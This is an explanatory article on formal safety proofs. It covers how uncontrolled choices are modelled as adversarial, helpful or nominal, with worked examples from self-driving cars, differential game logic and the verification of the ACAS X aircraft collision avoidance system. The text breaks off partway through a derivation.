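# Modelling uncontrolled choices as adversarial or benign when proving AI systems safe

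## Choices that a safety proof does not control

A formal safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system will never do a specified harmful thing. It consists of a model of how the system and its surroundings can behave, a property that every behaviour in the model must satisfy, and a derivation showing that they all do. Engineers already write such proofs for aircraft controllers and other critical software, and some researchers want them for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The certificate holds relative to the world model, and most of the difficulty comes from that dependence.

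An uncontrolled choice is a choice in the model of a system that the system's designer does not make. When a self-driving car approaches a crosswalk, for example, its designer has written the braking rule but does not decide whether the pedestrian steps off the kerb or how large the radar's error will be. Whoever writes the model has to assume that each uncontrolled choice is made as badly as possible, helpfully, in one expected way, or by chance. Changing that assumption can change the same car from provably safe to provably unsafe.

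### States, runs and safety properties

A state is a snapshot of everything the model keeps track of. For the car that means its own position and speed, those of everyone nearby, the latest sensor readings and whatever the controller remembers. A run is one complete history, an infinite sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by a step that the model allows. (If the system halts, its last state repeats forever.)

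*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of acceptable runs. A program has the property if all of its runs are in that set. A safety property forbids some "bad thing" that must be irremediable, meaning that any run that violates the property does so by an identifiable point, after which no continuation can make up for it. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has a finite beginning σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β.

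"The car never touches a pedestrian while it is moving" is a safety property. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is not, because however long the car has dithered, it might still arrive. Alpern and Schneider call requirements of that second sort liveness properties. The distinction has a slightly comic consequence, which is that a car that never leaves the garage satisfies the safety property perfectly. (AI researchers often use "safety" more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues mean by it the most important requirements on a system's behaviour, whatever their logical form.)

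Proofs of safety properties usually rest on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every step the model allows, and rules out the unsafe outcome. For a car in traffic, the invariant might be that the gap ahead exceeds the stopping distance. If the model lets the vehicle in front brake hard, the prover has to show that the invariant still holds afterwards; otherwise, the proof does not cover hard braking.

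### Nondeterminism

A model is nondeterministic when it allows several next steps from the same state and gives no probabilities for them. *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, a textbook by Lee and Seshia, models pedestrians at a crosswalk with three states: nobody there, somebody waiting, and somebody crossing. When nobody is there, the model may stay in that state, or it may move to "waiting" and send a signal to the traffic light. Formally, the rule for the next step returns a set of possibilities, whereas in a deterministic model it returns only one.

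The designer of a traffic light doesn't need the detail of simulating the flow of pedestrians through a whole city. The simple model omits any information about likelihood, and a run in which no pedestrian ever arrives is valid in it.

*Determinism* (Lee, 2021) emphasises that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems. A nondeterministic model of a pedestrian therefore does not imply that pedestrians are random or have free will. Stoelinga's *An introduction to probabilistic automata* quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare as saying that nondeterminism comes from "the deliberated decision to ignore the factors which influence the selection".

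Producing a single run from a nondeterministic model requires settling its choices. A strategy is a rule that settles a player's choices based on what the player has seen so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities over actions, and calls it memoryless if it depends only on the current state. "Brake whenever the gap is under 30 metres" is memoryless, while "brake if the gap has shrunk for three readings in a row" requires memory. The pedestrian in the model can have a strategy too. If every player has a strategy and neither the strategies nor the model involve chance, exactly one run is possible from each starting state.

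### Three things that look like nondeterminism

Nondeterministic choices are most often confused with random ones. If someone flips a fair coin a hundred times, about half the flips will very likely come up heads. Stoelinga points out that a nondeterministic choice follows no such law, and that even calling all its sequences equally likely would assign them probabilities. Probability is the right model for events that behave randomly, such as bit losses in a communication channel that loses one bit in a hundred, but not for the order in which parallel components take their turns, an example from the lecture slides *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2011) for the verification tool PRISM.

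Replacing a probability with a bare choice is safe, at least for a worst-case claim. *Five Kinds of Nondeterminism* (Computer Things newsletter, 2025) gives the example of a program that crashes when a random number is below 0.001. The specification allows "return or crash", since a crash is possible whatever the odds. Replacing a bare choice with a probability adds information that somebody has to justify.

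*Refinement for Probabilistic Systems with Nondeterminism* (2011) rejects the distinction between nondeterminism and probability. It takes the Bayesian view that nondeterminism is only incomplete knowledge of the real probabilities, and represents it by probabilities with unknown parameters. This changes a safety proof less than one might expect, because the prover still has to establish the property for every value of the parameters. The view also fits road users poorly, because they react to the vehicles around them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them. A modeller can add parameters for such reactions too, but those parameters then play the same role as a free choice.

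The modeller's ignorance of a fixed fact is a different case. Suppose the car always pulls slightly to the same side when it brakes, but the designer does not know which side. If the model treats the side as a fresh choice at every braking, it allows runs in which the car pulls left, then right, then left again. Over ten brakings the model allows 1,024 histories, of which only two are possible for the real car. A proof that covers all 1,024 therefore still covers the real car. But such a proof may not exist, because a controller that could have learned the direction from the first braking cannot do so in a model where the direction may change at the next one.

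*On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2019) criticises models that let a coin's unknown bias change with the memory of whoever acts on the flip, because this behaviour is unrealistic and makes the analysis too pessimistic. Suilen and colleagues call the uncertainty static if earlier choices restrict later ones, and dynamic if they don't. Treating a changing quantity as fixed is a worse error, because it leaves out runs that can really happen. A modeller makes this error by treating the grip of the road as an unknown constant when it changes with every puddle.

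Finally, a specification may deliberately leave a choice to the engineer. In *Underspecification, Inherent Nondeterminism and Probability in Sequence Diagrams*, Refsdal, Runde and Stølen give the example of a cash machine that has to hand over the money and return the card, in either order. The engineer may build a machine that only ever uses one of the two orders. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) expresses this permission as δ_impl ⊆ δ_spec, meaning that the implementation's steps are a subset of the steps the specification allows. Other choices must stay open in the implementation. Refsdal and colleagues contrast the cash machine with a password generator, which would be ruined if the engineer kept only one of the allowed outputs.

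The car's specification might require it to begin braking within 200 milliseconds. An engineer can choose to build a car that takes 50, but can't choose whether the pedestrian stays on the kerb. The two kinds of choice can look identical in a diagram. Stoelinga lists the external environment, freedom for the implementer and incomplete information among the standard uses of nondeterministic notation, so a reader has to find out from the accompanying text what a given fork means.

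### Where the choices enter a self-driving car

Other road users are the obvious case. They belong to the environment model, the part of the formal model that describes what the world outside the system can do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest giving each human a set of possible behaviours and having the verifier check the specification against all of them. Someone must then decide which behaviours to leave out of the set, because no car that drives at all is safe if a pedestrian can appear from anywhere at any speed.

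The PlusCal tutorial page *Nondeterminism* describes the usual situation, in which the engineer may know the range of readings a sensor could give but not which one it will give. The controller acts on these readings and never on the true state. If the radar can be wrong by two metres, a rule to brake when the reading falls below 30 metres may not take effect until the true gap is 28. Computer Things also mentions an object physically blocking the sensor, in which case the two-metre bound no longer applies.

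The controller's own decisions can also count as uncontrolled, because in an AI system a learned planner often makes them, and the person writing the proof may not want to model a neural network in detail. Computer Things describes a consulting project in which a machine read a message, went through a long, deterministic workflow, and ended in one of three states. The model left out the workflow and let the machine end in any of the three. This was simpler, and it also covered bugs, since a wrong final state was already among the allowed ones. A proof about the car can likewise replace the planner with "any acceleration within these limits". The proof then still holds after the network is retrained, as long as something keeps its output within the limits.

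Uncontrolled choices also arise in code and hardware. Suppose a variable starts at 1, and one thread of a program adds 1 to it three times while another thread copies it. The copy can be 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on timing. In the car, the variable might be the speed estimate that the braking routine reads. *Nondeterminism and Guarded Commands* (Apt and Olderog, 2022) shows how to rewrite parallel programs as nondeterministic ones in which each possible interleaving of the threads' steps is a possible execution.

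Even a single-threaded C program can leave choices open, because the language does not fix the order of some evaluations. Kamburjan and Wasser (2022), in *The Right Kind of Non-Determinism*, model each permitted order as a choice and verify the program for all of them. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) observes that the compiled code is deterministic. Evaluation order is therefore an uncontrolled choice for a car maker who buys the compiler, although the people who wrote the compiler were free to choose it. Hardware failures are different because engineers often have failure rates for components. *Demonic variance and a non-determinism score for Markov decision processes* (2024) treats such failures as probabilistic, and concurrency and unknown operating environments as nondeterministic. A model of one car may well need both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices.

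### "For all" and "there exists"

When a model forks and only one of the two branches ends in a collision, the car counts as safe if the safety property has to hold on some branch, but not if it has to hold on all branches.

Apt and Olderog trace both conventions through the history of computing. The nondeterministic automata that Michael Rabin and Dana Scott introduced in 1959 accept a word if at least one run succeeds, even if others fail. Under the convention that Edsger Dijkstra adopted in 1975, a program is correct only if all its executions give the right result. Robert Floyd's program for the eight queens puzzle picks a row for each column of a chessboard and aborts if the new queen attacks an earlier one. The program is correct under the first convention, because some sequence of picks places all eight queens, but incorrect under Dijkstra's, because it aborts if it picks row 1 twice.

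Using "for all" for the pedestrian's move treats it as an adversarial choice, so the proof must show that the car avoids a collision whatever the pedestrian does. "There exists" treats the move as a helpful choice. The proof then shows only that the pedestrian could do something that avoids a collision, such as jumping out of the way, which is true of nearly any car. For the controller, "there exists" can be sensible to prove because it establishes that a safe manoeuvre is available, but somebody then has to build a controller that takes it.

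A model's author cannot avoid deciding how to interpret the choices in it. Alpern and Schneider's definition requires all runs to lie in the property, so every choice, including the controller's, is read as "for all" unless the author specifies otherwise. Program logics provide separate rules for the "for all" and "there exists" readings. The author can also replace a choice with nominal behaviour (one expected behaviour, such as "the pedestrian waits for the light") or a probability.

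The order of the choices also matters. Suppose the pedestrian can dodge left or right and the car can swerve left or right. For every dodge, some swerve avoids a collision. But a car that must commit first needs a single swerve that works for every dodge, and there may not be one. Suilen and colleagues give a related warning about models in which an imaginary opponent, "nature", picks the unknown probabilities. The best strategy and how well it does can both depend on whether nature sees the agent's last action.

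### What "proved safe" leaves out

Suppose a manufacturer announces that its car is proved safe at crosswalks, meaning that the moving car never touches a pedestrian. The proof could be based on either of these two invented sets of picks.

| Uncontrolled choice | Proof A | Proof B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian | For all paths at up to 2 metres per second | Nominal: waits for the light |
| Radar reading | For all readings within 2 metres of the truth | Nominal: equals the true gap |
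| Planner | For all accelerations within set limits | There exists a safe acceleration |
| Threads | For all execution orders | Nominal: one fixed order |
| Brakes | Nominal: always work | Nominal: always work |

Even if both derivations are flawless, a car covered by Proof B could still hit everyone who crosses against the light, and even people who wait for it, because a safe acceleration can exist without the planner choosing it. Proof A is much stronger, but it does not cover a running child or a brake failure. Until the manufacturer lists the picks, "proved safe" could mean either of these or something else.

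The argument that the picks fit the real road belongs in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in aviation, rail and medical devices often require one. A safety case can include a formal proof, but the derivation contains no evidence about how fast people walk. Testing does not remove the need for such evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a car that drives a million miles without an intervention, from which one might infer a failure rate below one in a million miles. That inference holds only if other drivers keep behaving as they did during the test.

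## Adversarial, helpful and nominal readings of the same choice

The two invented proofs about the crosswalk differ because they use different readings of the same choices. Let N be the set of outcomes that a model allows for a choice, and let Q be the condition that the designer wants to hold afterwards, such as "no collision". Under the adversarial reading, the claim is that every outcome in N satisfies Q. Under the helpful reading, the claim is that at least one does. Under the nominal reading, the modeller names one outcome n from N and claims only that n satisfies Q. The three claims are equivalent if N has exactly one member, so the reading matters only where the model allows more than one outcome.

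### From Floyd to Broy and Wirsing

In 1967 Robert Floyd extended ordinary flowcharts with an assignment, x := choice(t), that may give x any whole number from 1 to t, and with a label of "success" or "failure" on each end point. As Apt and Olderog explain, only the runs that end in success count as computations of the algorithm, as in the eight queens program. Floyd also showed how to turn such a flowchart mechanically into a conventional program that backtracks, meaning that it tries a pick, undoes it if it leads to failure, and tries the next. Backtracking lets a real machine make helpful choices, but only where a bad pick can be undone. A program can take a queen off the board and try another square, but an aircraft that has descended into another one can't go back and climb instead.

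Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, took the opposite convention. A guarded command is an instruction with a condition, its guard, in front of it, and the instruction may run only if the guard is true. This program sets m to the larger of x and y:

    if x ≥ y → m := x
     ▯ y ≥ x → m := y
    fi

When x equals y, both guards are true and the machine may run either instruction. Both give the right answer, as Dijkstra's convention requires, so the program doesn't need to specify which one runs. Dijkstra admitted to "a considerable mental resistance" to the idea, because on the hardware he was used to, a program that behaved differently on two runs usually meant the machine was broken.

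By 1981 there were enough conventions around that Broy and Wirsing, in *On the Algebraic Specification of Nondeterministic Programming Languages*, sorted them into kinds, among them demonic, angelic and erratic nondeterminism. Their test is what happens when a program might run forever. Consider a program that either stops or starts itself again, with the same choice each time round. If the choice is demonic, the possibility of an endless run counts as a certainty, and the program is equivalent to one that always loops. If the choice is angelic, it avoids the endless branch, and the program is equivalent to one that simply stops. An erratic choice happens during the run with no regard to where it leads, which makes the program equivalent to neither. (They also describe a "loose" kind, where whoever implements the language settles the choice before the program runs.)

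Erratic choice is probably closest to what an engineer means by "we don't know what it will do". Unless someone can assign probabilities to its outcomes, it differs little from adversarial choice in a safety proof, because the prover has to cover every possible outcome in both cases.

The meanings of "angelic" and "demonic" have shifted since. Broy and Wirsing's angelic choice avoids endless loops but does not pick the good results among the runs that end. The rule they associate with it therefore requires every result of a terminating run to satisfy Q, and *A Taxonomy of Hoare-Like Logics* (Verscht and Kaminski, 2024) calls that rule demonic. Broy and Wirsing also mention Floyd's search programs under demonic choice, whereas Apt and Olderog put them under angelic choice. Apt and Olderog could not trace who first used the terms, though people often credit Tony Hoare. Verscht and Kaminski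 use them in what is now the usual sense, in which demonic choices are adversarial, so all runs must succeed, and angelic choices are helpful, so only one run must.

### Weakest preconditions

Dijkstra's paper also introduced a way of calculating whether a program is correct. The weakest precondition of a program S for a condition Q, written wp(S, Q), is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish in a state satisfying Q. It is called "weakest" because it includes every such starting state.

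The calculation runs backwards from the result. For an assignment, the rule is to substitute the new value into Q: the program m := x establishes m ≥ y exactly when x ≥ y. For S followed by T, the rule is wp(S; T, Q) = wp(S, wp(T, Q)), so one first works out what T needs and then asks how S could provide it. For a choice between two programs C and D, Hesselink (1992), in *Processes and formalisms for unbounded choice*, gives both laws:

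- Adversarial choice: wp(C or D, Q) = wp(C, Q) **and** wp(D, Q)
- Helpful choice: wp(C or D, Q) = wp(C, Q) **or** wp(D, Q)

With more than two options, the "and" becomes "for all" and the "or" becomes "there exists". *Total Outcome Logic* (2024) traces the helpful version to a 1978 paper by Hoare, who called it the weakest *possible* precondition.

Dijkstra's definition requires the program to finish, which doesn't suit a flight controller that is supposed to keep running. Verscht and Kaminski define "liberal" variants that count an endless run as acceptable. They also show that the helpful and liberal adversarial readings are dual: the states from which some run ends in a crash are exactly those where the liberal adversarial claim "no run ends in a crash" is false. An engineer can therefore use the helpful reading to find bugs, since a proof that the environment could bring about a collision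 refutes the adversarial safety claim.

Adversarial and helpful choice also behave differently when there are several hazards. One of Dijkstra's basic properties is that wp(S, P) and wp(S, Q) together equal wp(S, P and Q). So if one team proves that the aircraft never hits traffic and another proves that it never hits the ground, the two proofs together show that it avoids both. Hesselink shows that this property fails for helpful choice. If a program sets i to 0 or 1 by helpful choice, it can establish either i = 0 or i = 1, but not both at once. He remarks that the command "seems to guess the postcondition". In the same way, one proof may show that the controller can always avoid the traffic by descending, and another that it can always clear the mountain by climbing. Both proofs are valid, but there may be no manoeuvre that avoids both hazards.

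### Climb or descend

Two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude. The designer writes the controller for one of them, the protected aircraft. The other is the intruder, the usual aviation term for a nearby aircraft that may pose a threat. Each climbs or descends once, and they are safe only if their choices differ. If a is the protected aircraft's choice and b is the intruder's, then Q is a ≠ b.

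Suppose the protected aircraft chooses first. The calculation works backwards, so it starts with the intruder's choice. If the intruder climbs, Q holds only if the protected aircraft descended. If the intruder descends, Q holds only if the protected aircraft climbed. The adversarial reading joins these two conditions with "and". The protected aircraft cannot have both climbed and descended, so the result is false. The helpful reading joins them with "or", and the result is true because the protected aircraft must have done one or the other. The last step, the protected aircraft's own choice, doesn't change either result, however that choice is read, because both of its options lead to the same value.

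If the intruder chooses first, the same calculation applies with the roles exchanged. That gives all the combinations:

| Protected aircraft | Intruder | Safe if the protected aircraft chooses first? | Safe if the intruder chooses first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For all | For all | No | No |
| There exists | For all | No | Yes |
| For all | There exists | Yes | No |
| There exists | There exists | Yes | Yes |

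In this small example, only the reading of the last choice matters, because whoever moves last can always make the choices match or differ.

Most designers want the second row, because they will write the protected aircraft's controller and have no say over the intruder. Its answer depends on the order of the quantifiers, as it did for the dodging pedestrian and the swerving car. We have a reply to every choice the intruder makes, which is to do the opposite, so ∀b ∃a (a ≠ b) is true. But ∃a ∀b (a ≠ b) is false, because climbing fails if the intruder climbs and descending fails if it descends, which leaves us no single choice that is good against both. The second statement implies the first, since a choice that is good against everything would also serve as a reply to everything, but the first does not imply the second.

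The weakest preconditions also give the controller its rule. Dijkstra derived his program for the larger of two numbers by computing when each assignment would work and using the answer as its guard. Here, a := climb works exactly when the intruder descends, and a := descend works exactly when it climbs:

    if b = descend → a := climb
     ▯ b = climb → a := descend
    fi

This is a strategy, and the proof is useful only if the aircraft follows it. Mamouras (2016), in *Synthesis of Strategies Using the Hoare Logic of Angelic and Demonic Nondeterminism*, builds a proof system for synthesizing such strategies in programs with both angelic and demonic choices. A claim in his system means that the angel has a strategy that works whatever the demon does, and annotations in the proof record that strategy.

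The controller's rule uses b, so it works only if the controller knows b. If the intruder commits first but its radio message arrives a second after the protected aircraft has to act, the controller can't use the rule. The only rules left are "always climb" and "always descend", and each leads to a collision under one of the intruder's options. The right formula is therefore ∃a ∀b, and it is false. If the intruder doesn't know the protected aircraft's choice either, it can't guarantee a collision, because neither of its options leads to a collision with both of the protected aircraft's. A failed adversarial proof therefore means that nobody has shown safety to be guaranteed, not that the aircraft will crash.

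Hesselink has a similar arithmetic example. One side sets i to 0 or 1, the other side then either adds 1 or leaves i alone, and the target is i = 1. The helpful side can guarantee the target if it moves second, but not if it moves first. He uses the example to show that "do a, then choose between b and c" is not always equivalent to "choose between a-then-b and a-then-c". The two are equivalent for programs with only adversarial choices, but when a contains a helpful choice, the second version lets that choice depend on whether b or c will follow. A modeller who tidies a file by moving the environment's choices to the top may therefore turn a false claim into a true one without noticing.

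So the proof's stated environment assumption has to include something like "the intruder commits before the protected aircraft must act, and the protected aircraft learns which way the intruder went". This claim about radios and pilots needs evidence as much as any claim about climb rates.

### What a proof establishes under each reading

An adversarial proof covers everything the model allows. It assumes only that the intruder stays within N, so it holds even if the intruder is incompetent or does nothing.

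A proof that treats a choice as helpful establishes that safety is possible. If the choice is the designer's own, it is the designer's job to achieve that safety. *A Decision Procedure for Probabilistic Kleene Algebra with Angelic Nondeterminism* (2025) attributes demonic choices to an external agent outside the programmer's control and angelic choices to the programmer. Mamouras likewise uses angelic choice for implementation details still open, and demonic choice for thread scheduling, sensor readings and user input.

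*Reasoning About Interactive Systems*, by Back, Mikhajlova and von Wright, instead classifies agents by their interests. It treats a computation as a contract between several agents. Those "whose side we are taking" together form the angel. All the others form the demon, and the prover assumes that they coordinate against the angel. In this account of interactive software, the user is the angel and the computer system is the demon, whereas Mamouras treats the user as a possible adversary. Both are reasonable, because Back and colleagues want to know whether a user can achieve their goals with the software, and Mamouras wants software that withstands any user.

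The roles can swap within a single proof. *Multi-language Program Logics (Extended Version)* (2026) relates an implementation to its specification. On the implementation side, the prover picks the angelic values and must handle all the demonic ones, while on the specification side the roles are reversed. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "angelic" alone whether the prover picks the value or must handle every possible one.

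A helpful proof is much weaker when an outsider makes the choice. In the third row of the table, where the protected aircraft chooses first, the designer can prove that the intruder can avoid the protected aircraft whatever it does. This result has some use in designing airspace rules, but it rules out a collision only if the intruder's pilot sees the manoeuvre in time and knows to do the opposite.

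A nominal proof establishes safety along one behaviour. If the intruder is expected to descend, "climb" is a safe plan, but the proof does not cover an intruder that climbs. A proof about one run can sometimes be extended to all runs. *All for One and One for All* (2025) presents a program logic, called Angelic, in which the prover verifies a parallel program for one convenient ordering of its threads' steps. The result extends to every ordering only with a separate proof that the program's safety does not depend on the ordering. No such proof is possible for the two aircraft, because their safety depends on what the intruder does.

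People often describe both helpful and nominal assumptions as "benign", but the two can lead to different conclusions about safety. Suppose the protected aircraft has a learned planner that chooses first and may either climb or descend. If the intruder is helpful, the aircraft is safe because the intruder sees the choice and does the opposite. A nominal intruder descends as expected whatever the planner chooses, so the aircraft is not safe, because the planner may descend too.

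The two assumptions also need different evidence. For the nominal assumption, an engineer can count how often intruders descend in this situation, and can fit a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as one doesn't. The helpful assumption needs evidence that intruders respond correctly to whatever the protected aircraft does. A year of radar tracks in which nobody had to react provides almost no evidence of this, although it is good evidence about nominal behaviour.

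### Does an adversarial proof imply the other two?

A claim that holds under the adversarial reading usually holds under the helpful and nominal readings too. If every outcome in N satisfies Q, and N has at least one member, then some outcome satisfies Q, and so does the nominal outcome n, because n is in N. The same reasoning applies when there are several choices, so changing one "for all" to "there exists" never makes a true claim false if the order and everything else stay the same.

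The condition "everything else unchanged" is easy to violate. If the adversarial model covers intruders that climb at up to 1,500 feet per minute, and the intruder in the nominal flight profile climbs at 2,000, then n is not in N and the adversarial proof does not cover it. The implication also fails if the adversarial proof uses a simplified model without wind and the nominal proof uses a detailed model with wind.

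The other exception is an empty N, where a "for all" claim is true and a "there exists" claim is false. In Hesselink's algebra, an adversarial choice from no options establishes every condition and a helpful one establishes none, and these are the two extremes. *Angelic Processes* (Ribeiro, 2014) gives the usual name for the first extreme, "miracle", which means a program that can never be executed.

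A simple modelling mistake can leave the intruder with no available move. Suppose a modeller writes that the intruder may descend only above 10,000 feet and may climb only below 9,500 feet, and forgets the band in between. At 9,700 feet the intruder can do neither. The adversarial claim, "every move of the intruder keeps the aircraft apart", is then true even if the two are ten metres from each other, while the supposedly weaker claim, "some move of the intruder keeps them apart", is false. At that altitude the proof is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but gives no assurance of safety.

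Dijkstra's rule for guarded commands closes this gap by requiring both that every branch with a true guard leads to Q and that at least one guard is true. If none is, the program aborts and the weakest precondition is false. The same concern lies behind his "Law of the Excluded Miracle", wp(S, false) = false, which means that no program can achieve the impossible from any starting state.

Some later logics dropped the protection against miracles. Ribeiro recounts that Ralph Back, Joseph Morris and Carroll Morgan readmitted miracles in the refinement calculus, a theory for turning specifications into programs step by step, because this made the mathematics more general. Verscht and Kaminski's liberal adversarial precondition is also true wherever a program has no outcomes. In the contracts of Back and colleagues, an agent with no permitted option has breached the contract, which releases the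 other side from its obligations. Their correctness claim therefore means that the angel can either reach the goal or be released. This rule is sensible for assigning blame between two pieces of software, but two aircraft ten metres apart are still in danger if one of them is in breach. Anyone who relies on an adversarial proof in such a logic should also prove that the environment has at least one move in every state the system can reach.

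## Hybrid games and the aircraft collision avoidance proofs

In the climb-or-descend example, each aircraft moved once and no time passed between the moves. Real aircraft keep flying while their pilots decide, and either pilot can change course several times before the two pass each other. A model of such an encounter must combine discrete decisions with continuous motion described by differential equations, which makes it a hybrid system. If two players divide the decisions between them, it is a hybrid game. *Differential Game Logic* (Platzer, 2015) gives a notation for hybrid games and a logic for proving which player can win them. Platzer and several colleagues have applied this logic, and an older logic without an opponent, to ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed for airliners.

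### The moves

Platzer calls the players Angel and Demon and builds every game from seven kinds of move. In the table, θ is an arithmetic expression, ψ is a condition, and α and β are games.

| Move | Notation | Effect | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment | x := θ | x takes the value of θ | Nobody |
| Test | ?ψ | Nothing changes if ψ is true; if it is false, Angel loses | Nobody |
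| Differential equation | x′ = θ & ψ | x changes continuously, and ψ must stay true | Angel picks the duration |
| Choice | α ∪ β | One of the two games takes place | Angel |
| Sequence | α; β | α takes place, then β | Nobody |
| Repetition | α∗ | α takes place any finite number of times | Angel, after each round |
| Dual | αᵈ | α takes place with the roles exchanged | Demon makes Angel's choices, and the reverse |

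Angel therefore makes every choice outside a dual, and Demon makes the choices inside one, except that a dual within a dual returns the choice to Angel. A player who must move but has no permitted move loses at once, so a failed test inside a dual makes Demon lose.

Platzer, in *Hybrid Systems & Games*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a cart that two people push:

    ((a := 1 ∪ a := −1); (d := 1 ∪ d := −1)ᵈ; {x′ = v, v′ = a + d})∗

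Angel pushes the cart forwards or backwards with force a, and Demon then picks the direction of force d. The cart's position x and speed v follow the differential equation for as long as Angel chooses. Angel then decides whether to play another round.

### Two modalities, with and without an opponent

The game α contains only rules, and the goal comes from one of two logical operators, called modalities. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy that makes φ true at the end of α whatever Demon does, while [α]φ means that Demon has such a strategy whatever Angel does. Each player controls the same choices under both modalities.

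Suppose the cart starts at rest and the goal φ is v = 0. Then [cart]φ is true, because Demon can always push against Angel and cancel the force. If Demon must push first, the formula becomes false, because Angel can push the same way and let time pass.

The older differential dynamic logic has the same moves except the dual, so Demon has no choices. The formula [α]φ then means that φ holds after every run of α, which makes every choice in the model adversarial, while ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run, which makes every choice helpful. For the cart without its dual, [cart]φ is false because both people might push the same way, and ⟨cart⟩φ is true because they might push in opposite directions. Neither formula describes what the second person can achieve against the first.

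Nested modalities, as in [first push]⟨second push⟩φ, can express some games, but each formula fixes the number of exchanges in advance. A dual operator inside a loop allows any number of exchanges. Platzer proves that differential game logic can express properties that differential dynamic logic cannot.

Both logics evaluate φ only at the end of a run, but a [α]φ formula can still express that an aircraft is safe throughout its flight. Angel decides when each stretch of motion ends and when the repetition ends, so Demon can be sure of winning only if φ holds whenever Angel might stop.

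It therefore matters which player controls time. Platzer describes two robots, EVE and WALL·E, where EVE wants to stay close to WALL·E. In reality neither robot controls time, but if the model let EVE control it, she could win by letting no time pass. Platzer's model gives control to WALL·E because EVE has no reason to expect time to help her. The robots may not be rivals. Platzer uses the term "analytic competition" for cases where the only reason to model a contest is that neither side knows what the other wants.

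### Winning regions and determinacy

A player's winning region is the set of states from which that player has a winning strategy. The calculation runs backwards from the goal. For Demon's region, choices and sequences follow the rules for weakest preconditions, with Angel's choices adversarial and Demon's helpful. Motion and repetition need two more rules for a goal φ:

- For a differential equation on Angel's clock, φ must hold at every moment until the motion would leave ψ.
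- For α∗, the region is the largest set of states that all satisfy φ and from which Demon can get back into the set after every round.

The last rule describes a weaker kind of invariant than a system without players needs. Events in a round may break the invariant, as long as Demon has choices that restore it.

Computing these regions step by step is often impossible. In one of Platzer's examples, Angel wants a number x to end up between 0 and 1. Each round she may subtract 1, or she may add 1 and then let Demon increase x by any further amount. After one step of working backwards from the goal, the region where she can win includes every positive number below 2. After two steps it includes every positive number below 3, and so on, so it contains all the positive numbers only after infinitely many steps. The negative numbers can be added only after that, because Angel has to add 1 to raise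 a negative x, and Demon can then make x as large as he likes. Covering them all takes infinitely many more steps. In practice a person therefore proposes an invariant and a strategy, and a theorem prover checks them.

Hybrid games are determined, which means that in every state either Demon can force φ or Angel can force its opposite. In symbols, [α]φ is equivalent to ¬⟨α⟩¬φ. Determinacy depends on the rule that repetition must end. Suppose Demon sets x to 0 or 1 in each round, Angel decides whether to play again, and Angel needs x = 0 to win. If Demon sets x to 1 every time, Angel can avoid losing only by continuing forever. She has to stop eventually, so Demon wins. If endless play were allowed, neither player would have a winning strategy. The rule does not weaken a safety proof, because any run that violates a safety property does so after a finite time.

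Determinacy gives a false formula a definite meaning. If [α]φ is false for a collision avoidance game, then the intruder has a strategy in the model that forces a collision. This seems to contradict the climb-or-descend example, where two aircraft that could not see each other's choice could guarantee neither safety nor a collision. The difference is that Platzer's players take turns and see everything that has happened so far, and the determinacy theorem does not cover simultaneous or hidden moves. A false formula therefore describes an intruder that is better informed than a real one may be. (And a formula that nobody has managed to prove may still be true.)

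### The protected aircraft plays Demon

In the aircraft proofs, Demon is the protected aircraft and Angel is the intruder. The formulas have the form [α]¬NMAC, where NMAC stands for a near mid-air collision and [α] is Demon's modality, so Demon is the player trying to avoid the collision. Readers may expect the opposite, because "angelic" usually means helpful in program semantics.

The players' names are arbitrary, since [α]φ is equivalent to ⟨αᵈ⟩φ and an author could swap the players throughout. To read such a formula, one first uses the modality to identify which player must succeed, then counts the duals around each choice. Under [α], a choice inside an odd number of duals belongs to the protected side, so the prover needs only one good option. For any other choice, the prover has to handle every option.

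### Winning because the opponent is stuck

If Angel fails a test, Demon wins whatever the goal was. So Demon's winning region for ?ψ contains every state where ψ is false, including states where the aircraft have already collided.

The intruder that could descend only above 10,000 feet and climb only below 9,500 shows how this happens. As a hybrid game, its turn is

    (?(height > 10,000); descend) ∪ (?(height < 9,500); climb)

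At 9,700 feet, Angel fails every test she can choose, so [α]φ is true for any φ and the proof is vacuous.

If the protected aircraft can't pass a test on its own choices, Demon loses and the formula is false. Somebody will notice an overly strict test on the aircraft's choices because it makes the theorem impossible to prove, whereas an overly strict test on the opponent's choices makes the theorem easier to prove.

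### ACAS X against an intruder that flies straight

When a collision threatens, ACAS X gives the pilot a vertical advisory such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more" or "do not climb". The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It looks up its advice in a large table of scores, which the designers computed from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of needless alerts.

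In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the table indirectly. They worked out a safe region for each advisory, used a theorem prover to prove that following an advisory inside its region prevents a near collision, and then checked whether the table's advice fell inside these regions.

For a climb advisory, the region comes from the least that a compliant pilot may do. The pilot accelerates upwards at a rate a_lo until reaching the advised speed v_lo, and then holds that speed. Starting at vertical speed v, the aircraft has risen by the following amount after t seconds:

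- vt + a_lo t²/2 while it is still accelerating;
- v_lo t − (v_lo − v)²/(2a_lo) after that.

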